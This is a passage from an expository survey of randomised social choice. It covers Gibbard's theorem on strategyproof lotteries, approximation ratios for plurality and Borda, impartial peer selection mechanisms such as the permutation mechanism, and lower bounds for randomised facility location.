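Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules in which the rankings determine only each option's probability of winning. A ranking does not determine how a voter compares lotteries. Anna's ballot is the same whether she thinks the pool is nearly as good as the park or nearly as bad as the theatre. Gibbard therefore counted a rule as strategyproof only if it is truthful in expectation for all utilities that fit the voter's ranking. Equivalently, for every $k$, an honest ballot must give the voter the best available chance of getting one of their top $k$ options.

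A rule is *unilateral* if only one voter's ballot can affect the outcome, and *duple* if only two fixed options can ever win. A dictatorship is unilateral, and a majority vote between the park and the pool is duple. Such rules may also use chance, for example by tossing a coin to elect either Anna's first or second choice. This rule is strategyproof in Gibbard's sense, although Anna would lie if she knew the coin had selected her second choice.

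Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of rules that are each unilateral or duple. In the proof, one voter swaps two neighbouring options on their ballot. If the rule is strategyproof, the option that moves up cannot become less likely to win, and the chances of all options outside the swap stay the same. If a third option's chance did change, so would the total chance of all options above some point on the ballot. A voter who cared only about getting one of those options would then gain either by making the swap or by undoing it.

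As a result, the voters' ballots can interact only in limited ways. Suppose Anna swaps the park and the pool. If Ben swaps the theatre and the park, the pool's chance does not change, whether or not Anna has made her swap, so his swap does not alter the effect of hers. By repeating such steps, Gibbard showed that the effect of Anna's swap is the sum of two terms. One depends only on how the voters rank the park against the pool, and the other only on Anna's ballot. Terms of the first kind add up to duple rules, and terms of the second kind add up to unilateral ones.

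The deterministic theorem follows from this one. If a mixture elects an option with certainty, every rule in the mixture elects it, so a deterministic strategyproof rule is itself unilateral or duple.

Gibbard gives two simple examples of strategyproof lotteries. *Random dictatorship* draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice. The other rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the town's election, the pool beats the park and the theatre by two votes to one, and the theatre beats the park by the same margin. The chances of winning are:

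| | Park | Pool | Theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Vote on a random pair | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Carla no longer gains by lying. Under random dictatorship, putting the pool first would replace her 1/3 chance of the theatre with a 1/3 chance of the pool, which she likes less. Under the other rule, swapping the pool and the theatre in her ranking changes nothing, because the pool already beats the theatre.

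A rule is *ex post efficient* if it never elects an option when everybody prefers some other option to it. Voting on a random pair lacks this property, because if all three voters rank the pool first and the park second, the rule still draws the park and the theatre a third of the time and elects the park. With at least three options, the only strategyproof rules that are ex post efficient are random dictatorships, possibly with unequal chances for the voters.

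To see why, suppose the mixture contains a duple rule. It elects one of its two options even if everybody prefers a third, so efficiency excludes it. Suppose instead that the mixture contains a unilateral rule based on Anna's ballot, and that this rule sometimes elects $y$ although she ranks $x$ above $y$. The rule ignores the other ballots, so it would still sometimes elect $y$ if everybody ranked $x$ above $y$. Efficiency therefore excludes this rule too, leaving only rules that always elect one voter's first choice.

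The same conclusion holds under *unanimity*, which requires only that an option win for certain if everybody ranks it first. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the unanimity version to lotteries over sets of winners.

### An escape or a second impossibility?

Random dictatorship is much fairer than dictatorship, since every voter can have the same chance of being chosen to decide. But according to *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025), it is the only strategyproof rule that treats voters equally and respects unanimity. Gibbard regarded his theorem as a negative result and called all mixtures of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

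The main objection to random dictatorship is that it ignores compromises. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters with 1,000 different favourites who all have the same second choice. This second choice would beat any other option by 999 votes to 1, but random dictatorship never elects it. The vote on a random pair elects it only if it is one of the two options drawn from the 1,001, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

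Random dictatorship can also be worse for everybody than another lottery. Suppose Anna's utility is 1 for the park, 0.9 for the pool and 0 for the theatre, while Ben's is 1 for the theatre, 0.9 for the pool and 0 for the park. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while building the pool gives each 0.9. Gibbard proved that plain dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules based on rankings that never choose a lottery that is worse for everybody than another.

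*Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) shows that with $m$ options and at least three voters, no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a probability above $2/m$ of electing an option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. The vote on a random pair achieves this bound. Allowing options that everybody ranks below the same other option to win with a small probability does not help much. If this probability is at most $(1-\varepsilon)/m$, the rule must be a mixture in which random dictatorship has a weight of at least $\varepsilon$. With ten options and a limit of 1%, that weight is at least 90%.

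Randomisation therefore solves the problem of unequal power, but a designer who also wants efficiency still has essentially one rule to choose from.

### Approximating plurality and Borda

Another approach is to accept that a strategyproof rule will sometimes elect the wrong option and ask how far its winner's score falls short of the best score. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, did this for several voting rules. The ratios here are the inverses of his, which are at most 1.

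An option's plurality score is the number of voters who rank it first. With $n$ voters, a dictatorship over all options has a ratio of $n-1$, because the other voters may all share a favourite that differs from the dictator's. The other deterministic strategyproof rules do worse, because every voter may rank first an option that cannot win.

Random dictatorship has a ratio of at most $(\sqrt m + 1)/2$, however many voters there are. Suppose 12 voters choose among nine options, and one option gets four votes while the others get one each. The winner's expected score is $(4 \cdot 4 + 8 \cdot 1)/12 = 2$ and the best score is 4, so the ratio is 2, which equals the bound for $m = 9$.

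Procaccia showed that no strategyproof lottery can do much better. Suppose there are $m = k^2$ options and equally many voters. By Gibbard's theorem, the lottery draws either a duple or a unilateral rule. A duple rule involves only two of the $k^2$ options, so there are $k$ options that the duple rules rarely involve. Similarly, there are $k$ voters on whom the unilateral rules rarely depend. The adversary has each of the other $k^2 - k$ voters rank a different one of the other $k^2 - k$ options first. Given these voters' ballots, at least one of the $k$ rarely involved options has a chance of at most $1/k$ of being elected based on them. The adversary makes that option the first choice of the $k$ voters on whom the unilateral rules rarely depend.

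This option has $k$ votes and every other has at most one. The lottery elects it with probability at most $2/k$, so the winner's expected score is below $\frac{2}{k} \cdot k + 1 = 3$. The ratio is therefore at least $k/3 = \sqrt m/3$. With 100 options, the best ratio is between 3.3 and 5.5. These bounds assume that voters may have any preferences over the options. If the voters are also the candidates and care only about being chosen, a lottery can guarantee a ratio of 2.

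For Borda scores, a deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio of at least $m-1$ if it is restricted to two options and almost $n$ if it has a dictator. Electing an option uniformly at random achieves a ratio of 2 without using any votes, because the average score is $n(m-1)/2$ and no option can score more than $n(m-1)$. Procaccia's rule improves on this by drawing a voter at random and electing each option with probability proportional to the points it gets on that ballot. With four or more options, its ratio is at most $2 - 2/m$, which is 1.8 for ten options.

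The best possible ratio approaches 2 as the number of options grows. Procaccia proved this with Yao's principle, which works here even though the rules in the lottery need not be individually truthful. It is enough that each rule either depends on a single ballot or can elect only two options. The adversary picks a star option at random and puts it in a random position among the top $\sqrt m$ places of each ballot. The other options rotate through the remaining places, so each gets at most about half of the star's score. A rule that depends on one ballot cannot distinguish the star from the other options near the top, so it elects the star with probability at most $1/\sqrt m$. A rule restricted to two options includes the star with probability at most $2/m$. If the star is not elected, the winner has at most about half of the best score.

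Randomised rules have much better guarantees than deterministic ones, but for Borda, picking an option at random without looking at the votes achieves most of the improvement. Procaccia found it hard to argue that his results circumvent the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. He pointed out, however, that his rules are more sensible than a random draw, since a vote between a random pair of options never elects one that loses to every other.

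### Reporting utilities and relaxing strategyproofness

Ballots could ask for utilities instead of rankings, so that voters can report how much they like a compromise. Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that even then, every strategyproof lottery that respects unanimity is a random dictatorship, provided each voter has a single favourite. Dutta and colleagues later gave a simpler proof.

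For example, suppose two voters have utilities from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. The rule elects the option that is neither voter's favourite if both give it at least 0.5, and otherwise tosses a coin between their favourites. Anna's utilities are 1 for the pool, 0.9 for the park and 0 for the theatre. Ben's are 1 for the theatre, 0.6 for the pool and 0 for the park. If both are honest, the rule tosses a coin between the pool and the theatre, and Anna's expected utility is 0.5. If she instead claims that the park is her favourite and gives the pool 0.9, the pool is neither voter's reported favourite and both give it at least 0.5, so it wins for certain and her utility is 1.

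Anna would not gain from lying if the rule gave the compromise only a small chance $p$ and otherwise tossed the coin. Lying would then give her $p + (1-p) \cdot 0.9/2$, which exceeds 0.5 only if $p$ is above about 9%. The closer a voter's utilities for the top two options are, the smaller $p$ must be, and if they can be arbitrarily close, $p$ must be 0. Dutta and colleagues found that the theorem fails if any two unequal utilities of a voter must differ by at least some fixed amount $\eta$. For two voters and three options, they constructed a strategyproof rule that can elect a compromise with probability up to $\eta/(1+\eta)$, or about 9% if $\eta = 0.1$. As $\eta$ shrinks to 0, any converging sequence of such rules that respect unanimity approaches a random dictatorship.

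*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) relaxes the incentive requirement so that a lie counts as a violation only if it would benefit the voter for all utilities that fit their ranking. Randomised rules that meet this condition can follow plurality as closely as the designer likes, but a voter with particular utilities may still gain by lying.

Lederer instead requires honesty to be best only for voters with certain utilities. One of his rules elects an option for certain if all but at most $k$ voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Under this rule, honesty is best for voters whose utility gap between their first and second choices is at least $k$ times the gap between their second and last choices.

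For instance, suppose $k = 1$ and there are 100 voters, of whom 98 rank the pool first, one ranks the theatre first, and Anna ranks the park first. If her utilities are 1 for the park, 0.9 for the pool and 0 for the theatre, voting honestly gives her an expected utility of $0.98 \cdot 0.9 + 0.01 \cdot 1 = 0.892$. If she votes for the pool instead, it wins for certain and she gets 0.9. If she valued the pool at only 0.4, lying would lower her expected utility.

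Lederer also proved a limit for rules that are ex post efficient and strategyproof for voters who are almost indifferent between their top two options. If $\ell$ of the $n$ voters rank an option first, such a rule cannot guarantee that option a probability much higher than $\ell/n$. Random dictatorship with equal chances already guarantees exactly $\ell/n$.

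## Selecting a winner from among the voters: an infinite ratio becomes 2

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. When a group gives a prize to one of its own members, we can plausibly make the simpler assumption that each member just wants to win. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies this case. Each of $n$ agents nominates any number of the others, or nobody, and a rule selects exactly $k$ winners. The aim is to maximise the winners' total nominations. An agent's utility is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The agents could be websites that link to each other, or researchers who review for a conference to which they have submitted papers.

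The obvious rule of picking the agents with the most nominations is not strategyproof. Suppose there is one prize, Anna and Ben nominate each other, and nobody else is nominated. If ties are broken alphabetically, Anna wins. But if Ben withdraws his nomination of Anna, he wins one to zero.

Under a strategyproof rule, an agent's own nominations cannot affect that agent's chance of winning, a property later papers call *impartiality*. If two ballots gave Ben different chances, he would lie whenever his honest ballot was the one with the lower chance. His ballot may still affect which of the others win, but he has no reason to lie because he doesn't care which of them do. The results also hold if agents care about their nominees, as long as winning themselves comes first. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (2025) studies agents who care about who wins when they lose.

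The organiser could solve the problem by paying every loser what winning is worth. Nobody would then mind losing, and the rule could pick the agents with the most nominations. However, Alon and colleagues show that the organiser may have to pay every loser even under a scheme that pays only those who could have won by lying.

### Why deterministic rules fail

With one prize, the proof needs only two agents, Anna and Ben. They nominate each other, and nobody else has a nomination. A deterministic rule with a finite ratio must choose one of them, say Anna. Now Ben withdraws his nomination of Anna. He still loses, because his ballot cannot affect whether he wins. But he is now the only agent with a nomination, so the winner has none and the ratio is infinite.

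Requiring every agent to nominate exactly one other agent does not help much. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) cites a theorem by Holzman and Moulin that, in this case, every deterministic impartial rule sometimes selects an agent with no nominations or passes over an agent whom everybody else nominated.

Alon and colleagues proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a finite ratio, even when it selects $n-1$ of the $n$ agents. To have a finite ratio, a rule only needs to select at least one agent with a nomination whenever such an agent exists. With $n-1$ places, it fails to do so only if it rejects the one agent who has all the nominations.

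Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla compete for two places, and Anna and Ben win when there are no nominations. Consider only inputs in which all nominations are for Carla. As soon as she has one, she must win a place, since the others have none. The remaining winners follow from strategyproofness:

| Who nominates Carla | Winners |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Anna and Ben |
| Only Anna | Anna and Carla |
| Only Ben | Ben and Carla |
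| Anna and Ben | Carla |

In the second row, Anna must still win because only her own ballot has changed, so there is no place left for Ben. By the same argument, Anna must lose in the third row. The fourth row differs from the third only in Anna's ballot, so Anna must lose there too. It differs from the second only in Ben's ballot, so Ben must also lose. Only Carla can win, but the rule has to fill two places.

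Since $k < n$, at least one agent, say Zoe, loses when there are no nominations. The general proof counts winners over all inputs in which every nomination is for Zoe. Each of the other $n-1$ agents either nominates her or does not, so there are $2^{n-1}$ such inputs. A rule with a finite ratio selects Zoe in all of them except the one without nominations, so it selects her $2^{n-1}-1$ times, which is an odd number.

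For any other agent, say Anna, we can pair up the inputs that differ only in her ballot. By strategyproofness, she wins in both inputs of a pair or in neither, so she wins an even number of times. The same is true of everyone except Zoe, who wins an odd number of times, so the total number of wins is odd. But the rule selects $k$ winners in each input, so the total is $k \cdot 2^{n-1}$, which is even. This is a contradiction, so no such rule exists. In the table above, the total is seven when it should be eight.

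Nobody nominates more than one agent in these inputs, so the result also holds if each agent has a single optional vote. Alon and colleagues apply it to a variant of the television show *Survivor* in which each member of a tribe may vote for one person they trust. No deterministic strategyproof rule for eliminating one member can always protect a member who received all the votes cast.

### The best lottery has a ratio of 2

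Choosing the winners at random, without looking at the nominations, is strategyproof and has a ratio of $n/k$. This ratio is finite but poor for a single prize in a large group.

The example with Anna and Ben gives a lower bound for any lottery that awards one prize. When they nominate each other, at least one of them, say Ben, wins with probability at most 1/2. If Ben withdraws his nomination, his chance stays the same because the rule is truthful. He is now the only agent with a nomination, so the winner's expected number of nominations is at most 1/2, while the maximum is 1. The ratio is therefore at least 2. The argument uses only the probabilities of winning, so the bound covers every rule that is truthful in expectation.

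Alon and colleagues came within a factor of two of this bound with a *random partition*. The organiser tosses a coin for each agent to decide whether they are a juror or a candidate. The candidate with the most nominations from jurors wins, and if there are no candidates, the organiser picks someone at random. For any fixed result of the coin tosses, this is a deterministic strategyproof rule, because jurors cannot win and candidates' nominations do not count. The lottery is therefore universally truthful. Auction designers use a similar idea when they base some bidders' prices on the bids of others.

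Let Carla be the agent with the most nominations, and let $\Delta$ be the number she receives. She is a candidate with probability 1/2. When she is, the winner has at least as many nominations from jurors as she does, and on average half of her $\Delta$ nominators are jurors. The winner's expected total is therefore at least $\Delta/4$, so the ratio is at most 4. The ratio comes arbitrarily close to 4 in a large group where the only nomination is Anna's for Ben, because that nomination counts only if Anna is a juror and Ben is a candidate.

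Every fixed division into jurors and candidates has an infinite ratio, because all nominations might come from candidates. A lottery over these divisions still has a finite ratio, as did giving the painting to a random buyer.

Alon and colleagues conjectured that a ratio of 2 was possible, and Fischer and Klimm (2013) proved it in *Optimal Impartial Selection* with the *permutation mechanism*. The mechanism considers the agents one at a time in random order. The first becomes the leader, with a score of 0. It counts each newcomer's nominations from earlier agents, except any from the current leader. If the count is at least the leader's score, the newcomer takes the lead. The old leader can no longer win, so if they nominated the newcomer, that nomination is added to the newcomer's score. The last leader wins the prize. The mechanism uses an agent's nominations only after that agent has lost,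 so nobody can affect their own chances.

Suppose Anna and Ben nominate Carla, and Carla nominates Anna. If the order is Carla, Anna, Ben, then Carla leads first with a score of 0. Carla's nomination of Anna does not count yet, so Anna's count is also 0, which is enough to take the lead. Carla's nomination then counts, which raises Anna's score to 1. Ben has no nominations, so Anna wins. Anna also wins if the order is Carla, Ben, Anna, and Carla wins in the other four orders. The winner has $(4 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1)/6 = 5/3$ nominations on average and the maximum is 2, so the ratio is 1.2 on this input. The random partition gives an average of 5/4 and a ratio of 1.6.

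A lemma from *Impartial Selection and the Power of Up to Two Choices* (Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm, 2017) allows a short proof that the ratio never exceeds 2. The lemma is that, for any order, the winner has the largest number of nominations from earlier agents. Let $d$ be this number, and suppose Carla has $d$ nominations from agents before her. When she comes forward, her count is $d$, or $d-1$ if the leader nominated her. She therefore takes the lead with a score of $d$ unless the leader already has that score. After that, nobody can take the lead with a lower score.

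Let Carla be the agent with the most nominations overall, $\Delta$. Each of her nominators comes before her with probability 1/2, so she has $\Delta/2$ nominations from earlier agents on average. The winner has at least as many on average, so the ratio is at most 2. Each fixed order gives a deterministic strategyproof rule, so the lottery is also universally truthful. The best ratio is therefore 2 for both kinds of randomised truthfulness and infinite for deterministic rules.

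The hardest inputs have few nominations. Fischer and Klimm showed that the random partition's ratio is at most 8/3 if the leading agent has two nominations and about 2.28 if that agent has ten. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2019), in *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, cite a rule by Bousquet and colleagues that comes close to the optimum when the leading agent has very many nominations.

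More winners also make the problem easier for randomised mechanisms. A mechanism by Alon and colleagues divides the agents at random into about $k^{1/3}$ groups and fills an equal share of the places from each group, counting only nominations from outside it. The ratio approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

### Resisting coalitions

Two agents can gain by colluding under the permutation mechanism. If nobody is nominated, the last agent in the random order wins, so each of 100 agents has a 1% chance. If Anna and Ben agree to nominate each other, the later of the two wins, so each has a 50% chance.

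A rule is *group strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all of its members. Choosing the winners at random is group strategyproof and has a ratio of $n/k$. Alon and colleagues proved that no group-strategyproof lottery has a ratio below $(n-1)/k$. With one winner and 100 agents, the best ratio is therefore between 99 and 100.

The proof starts with no nominations. At least two agents, say Anna and Ben, win with probability at most $k/(n-1)$, since otherwise the expected number of winners would exceed $k$. Suppose they nominate each other. They cannot both gain, so at least one, say Anna, still wins with probability at most $k/(n-1)$. If Anna then withdraws her nomination of Ben, her probability of winning does not change, but she is now the only agent with a nomination. The expected total number of nominations received by the winners is therefore at most $k/(n-1)$,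 while the optimum is 1.

The proof uses only a pair of agents, so forbidding large coalitions would not help. Collusion between pairs is also a practical concern. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), which is about peer review with very large numbers of submissions, cites Naghizadeh and Liu, who analysed a US National Science Foundation pilot in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals. They found that even two colluding applicants could do significant harm. The pilot was not impartial, because applicants improved their own chances if their reviews agreed with others'. But the theorem shows that impartiality would not have been enough to prevent collusion.

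### Allowing fewer winners

The contradiction in the table with Carla arose because the rule had to fill both places. If it may leave a place empty, the table describes a consistent rule for those four inputs. Allowing empty places removes the impossibility when there are two or more prizes, but does not help when there is only one.

Bjelde and colleagues found the best deterministic rule for at most two winners. It fixes an order of the agents in advance, runs the permutation mechanism from left to right and then from right to left, and selects both winners, who may be the same person. Each of the leading agent's $\Delta$ nominators is to the left or right of that agent, so the selected agents together have at least $\Delta$ nominations. Any two agents together have at most $2\Delta$, so the ratio is at most 2.

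No deterministic rule does better. Let $k+1$ agents stand in a ring, each nominating the next. At least one of them, say Anna, must lose, and by strategyproofness she still loses if she withdraws her nomination. Then $k$ agents, including Anna, have one nomination each, so the winners have at most $k-1$ nominations where $k$ were possible. The ratio is therefore at least $k/(k-1)$, which is 2 for $k = 2$. The bounds are far apart for larger $k$. The rule that selects at most two agents has a ratio of at most $k$, so with ten places the best deterministic ratio is between 10/9 and 10, at least among rules that work for any number of agents.

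Lotteries also do better when they may select fewer than two agents. With three agents, this lowers the best ratio from 3/2 to 4/3.

In *Optimal Impartial Correspondences*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm let the number of winners vary and require every winner to have nearly as many nominations as the leading agent. If nobody nominates more than $d$ others, their rule selects at most $d+1$ winners, each within one nomination of the maximum.

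### Measuring the shortfall as a difference

The infinite ratio for one prize comes from inputs where the winner has no nominations and the best agent has one. In a large group, choosing that winner may be a small mistake. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore measure the difference between the highest number of nominations and the winner's. They found a lottery whose expected difference is on the order of $\sqrt n$ when everybody nominates exactly one other agent.

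By this measure, deterministic rules can do as well as the best lotteries known for this case. In *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion*, Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues give a deterministic rule whose shortfall is also on the order of $\sqrt n$, provided each agent nominates at most a constant number of others. But if agents may nominate as many others as they like, deterministic rules can guarantee only the trivial shortfall of $n-1$, while Caragiannis and colleagues have a lottery with a shortfall on the order of $n^{2/3} (\ln n)^{1/3}$. The advantage of randomisation here therefore depends on both the measure and how many others each agent may nominate.

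### Constraints and predictions

Organisers often cannot choose just any $k$ agents. An observatory has limited nights, and some proposals need more than others. A conference may have a quota for each track. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) allows any constraint under which a permitted set stays permitted when someone drops out. It also lets agents give each other scores instead of nominations.

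The random partition, which now selects the permitted set of candidates with the highest total score from jurors, still has a ratio of at most 4. The original proof still works because each member of the optimal set is a candidate half of the time, and on average half of its score comes from jurors. If each agent scores at most one other, there are lotteries with a ratio of 3 for limits like the observatory's and 2 for quotas like the conference's. The lower bound of 2 for a single prize applies to both kinds of constraint in general, so only the ratio of 2 is known to be optimal.

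Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, give the rule a guess about who has the most nominations, perhaps from an outside expert. A rule that always trusts the guess is optimal when it is right and has an infinite ratio when it is wrong. Let $r$ be the ratio a lottery guarantees when the guess is right, and $s$ the ratio it guarantees in any case. For one prize, they proved that

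$$\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{s} \le 1.$$

The example with Anna and Ben shows why. Suppose they nominate each other and the guess is Anna. If Anna withdrew her nomination of Ben, she would be the only nominee and the guess would be right, so her chance of winning must be at least $1/r$. If Ben withdrew his nomination instead, the guess would be wrong, so his chance must be at least $1/s$. An agent's withdrawal does not affect their own chance, so both bounds hold in the original input, where the two chances add up to at most 1.

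A modified permutation mechanism achieves every trade-off that this inequality allows. For example, the organiser can place the predicted agent three quarters of the way through the order and everybody else at random. Each nominator of the predicted agent then comes earlier with probability 3/4, which gives a ratio of 4/3 if the prediction is right and at most 4 if it is wrong. Improving on 2 when the prediction is right therefore raises the worst-case ratio above 2.

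With at most two winners, the deterministic rule avoids this trade-off. If the organiser puts the two predicted agents at opposite ends of the fixed order, each run counts all the nominations of one of them. The rule is then optimal when the prediction is right, and its ratio is at most 2 otherwise.

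## Placing facilities: where randomisation helps and where it does not

In peer selection, randomisation reduces the approximation ratio from infinity to 2. A town choosing where to build a library can achieve a ratio of 2 without randomisation, because building at the leftmost home makes the longest walk at most twice as long as necessary. How much randomisation improves on this depends on where people live, how many libraries the town builds, and whether it wants to minimise the longest walk or the total walking distance.

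### One library on a street

Suppose the homes lie on a line and the town wants to minimise the longest distance from any home to the library. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2. In their proof, Anna lives at 0, Ben lives at 1, and the rule builds at some point $y$. We can assume that $y$ is at least 1/2, because otherwise the same argument works with Anna and Ben swapped.

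If Ben lives at $y$ instead, the best location is $y/2$, where the longest distance is $y/2$. A rule with a ratio below 2 must then build strictly between 0 and $y$, which is some distance from Ben. If he claims to live at 1, the reports are 0 and 1 again and the rule builds at $y$, exactly where he lives, so the rule is not strategyproof. The argument still holds with more agents if they all live at 1/2 in both inputs.

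The adversary puts Ben's home exactly where the rule would build after his lie, but there may be no such place if the rule is a lottery. For example, if the town tosses a coin between the leftmost and the rightmost home, claiming to live at 1 gives Ben an expected walk of 1/2 wherever he lives between 0 and 1.

The proof for lotteries therefore works with expected distances. Wherever the library stands, its distances from 0 and from 1 add up to at least 1, so one agent, say Ben at 1, has an expected distance of at least 1/2. Now suppose Ben reports 2 instead of 1. The library's expected distance from 1 must still be at least 1/2, since otherwise Ben could gain by reporting 2 when he lives at 1. If the homes are at 0 and 2, the best location is 1, and a library at distance $\delta$ from it is $1 + \delta$ away from one of the homes. The expected longest distance is then at least 3/2 and the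 optimum is 1, so every lottery that is truthful in expectation has a ratio of at least 3/2.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz also found a lottery that achieves this bound. The facility goes at the leftmost home with probability 1/4, at the rightmost home with probability 1/4 and at their midpoint with probability 1/2. With homes at 0 and 1, the longest distance is 1 in the first two cases and 1/2 in the third. The average is 3/4 and the optimum is 1/2, so the ratio is 3/2.

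The weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 remove Ben's reason to exaggerate. The table shows how far he has to walk from his home at 1 after various reports, if Anna reports 0:

| Ben's report | Library at leftmost report (1/4) | Library at rightmost report (1/4) | Library at midpoint (1/2) | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 (honest) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
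| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

If Ben overstates his position by $t$, the midpoint moves by $t/2$, which reduces his expected distance from the facility by at most $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{t}{2} = \frac{t}{4}$. The rightmost report moves $t$ away from his home, which increases his expected distance by $\frac{1}{4} \cdot t$, so he cannot gain by overstating. The same comparison covers agents who live between the outermost homes, because they can change the outcome only by reporting a position beyond one of the ends. Procaccia and Tennenholtz showed that the lottery is also group strategyproof.

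### What the improvement depends on

An agent who knew that the town would build at the midpoint would lie, so this lottery is truthful in expectation but not universally truthful. The difference matters because, as Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, no universally truthful lottery on the line beats a ratio of 2 by a constant amount.

An argument used for a related problem in *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) shows why. If Anna lives to the left of Ben, a deterministic strategyproof rule with a finite ratio must build at the median of Anna's home, Ben's home and some fixed point $\tau$. This is a special case of a characterisation by Moulin (1980). Suppose an adversary draws one of 100 inputs at random: homes at 10 and 11, at 20 and 21, and so on. The point $\tau$ lies between the two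 homes in at most one of these inputs. In the other 99 the rule builds at somebody's home and has a ratio of 2, so its average ratio is at least 1.99. By Yao's principle, every lottery over such rules has a ratio of at least 1.99, and using more inputs brings the bound arbitrarily close to 2.

The result also depends on the order in which one takes the maximum and the average. The ratio of 3/2 is for the expected longest distance, whereas Barak and Talgam-Cohen study the longest expected distance. If the town tosses a coin to place the facility at one of the two outermost homes, 0 and 1, an agent at $x$ has an expected distance of $\frac{1}{2}x + \frac{1}{2}(1-x) = \frac{1}{2}$. No rule can guarantee everyone less, so the ratio for this measure is 1, and the lottery is even universally truthful. But after the toss, the agent at the other end always has to walk twice as far as necessary.

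### From the street to the plane

The proof of 3/2 gives a weaker bound in the plane because the library can move sideways. If two homes are 2 apart and the library stands $\delta$ to the side of their midpoint, each home is only $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ from it. On the street, a library $\delta$ from the midpoint is $1 + \delta$ from the further home. With $\delta = 1/2$, the bound drops from 3/2 to $\sqrt5/2$ (about 1.118). This became the best known lower bound for the plane when Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami (2024) proved it in *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions*.

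With only two agents, placing the library off the line between them helps. Gomes, Klumper and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms*, treat the two reported homes as opposite corners of a square and build at one of the other two corners, each with probability 1/2. With Anna at (0, 0) and Ben at (1, 0), the library goes to (1/2, 1/2) or (1/2, −1/2). Both agents are then $1/\sqrt2$ away from it, so the ratio is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.414. If Ben claims to live at $(1+t, 0)$, his distance increases to $\sqrt{(1+t^2)/2}$. Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026), in *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces*, found the same lottery independently and proved that it is optimal for two agents among rules that do not depend on the position, orientation or scale of the map. The result refuted a conjecture by Balkanski and colleagues that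 the library should always stand on the line between the two agents.

The sideways move can even replace the coin. Suppose that customers live along a straight road and a radio antenna may stand beside it. Let the outermost homes be at $L$ and $R$. Gomes and colleagues put the antenna next to their midpoint, at a distance of $(R-L)/2$ from the road. The squared distance from a home at $x$ is then

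$$\frac{(x-L)^2 + (x-R)^2}{2},$$

so an agent who pushes $L$ or $R$ outwards only increases their own distance. This deterministic rule has a ratio of $\sqrt2$, which is better than any lottery can do if the antenna has to stand on the road.

The opposite holds for large groups. Gomes and colleagues start by proving that if several agents who share a home change their reports, the library's expected distance from that home cannot fall. Otherwise, if the reports were changed one at a time, some single change would bring the library closer on average. An agent living there would then gain by making that change as a lie, so the mechanism would not be strategyproof.

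Now put a third of the agents at each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length $\sqrt3$, so that each corner is 1 away from the centre. The centre has the smallest total distance from the corners, so wherever the library stands, its distances from them add up to at least 3. At least one corner, say A, therefore has an expected distance of at least 1 from the library. Next, spread the agents from A evenly around the circle of radius $\sqrt3$ centred at A. This circle passes through the other two corners, so building at A would put every agent exactly $\sqrt3$ from the library.

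By the lemma, the library's expected distance from A is still at least 1. Moving the library sideways no longer helps, because there are agents all around the circle. Wherever it stands, some agent lives almost exactly opposite, at a distance of about $\sqrt3$ plus the distance from A to the library. The expected longest distance is therefore about $\sqrt3 + 1$ or more, so for large groups the ratio is at least $1 + 1/\sqrt3$, or about 1.577.

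An extra stage at the beginning improves this slightly. Nguyễn and colleagues begin with half the agents at a point O and half at a point A, 1 apart. Suppose the library's expected distance from O is at least 1/2. The agents at O then split up and move to the other two corners of the equilateral triangle centred at O with A as a corner. By the lemma, the library's expected distance from O is still at least 1/2, so its expected distance from one of the corners is at least $(1 + 2\sqrt7)/6 \approx 1.049$, compared with 1 in the argument above. The circle step then gives $1 + 1.049/\sqrt3 \approx 1.605$. Barak and Talgam-Cohen independently proved the same bound.

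### More dimensions: the bound rises to 2

Homes and facilities need not be places on a map. The same mathematics applies when a group has to settle on one position on several issues, with one dimension for each issue. In $d$ dimensions, Gomes and colleagues replace the triangle with a regular simplex, which has $d+1$ corners that are all equally far apart. The bound becomes

$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{2(d+1)}}.$$

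This bound is 1.5 for $d = 1$, matching the result for the street. It is about 1.612 for $d = 3$ and approaches 1.707 as $d$ grows. This method cannot give a stronger bound, because the simplex is the best starting arrangement for it.

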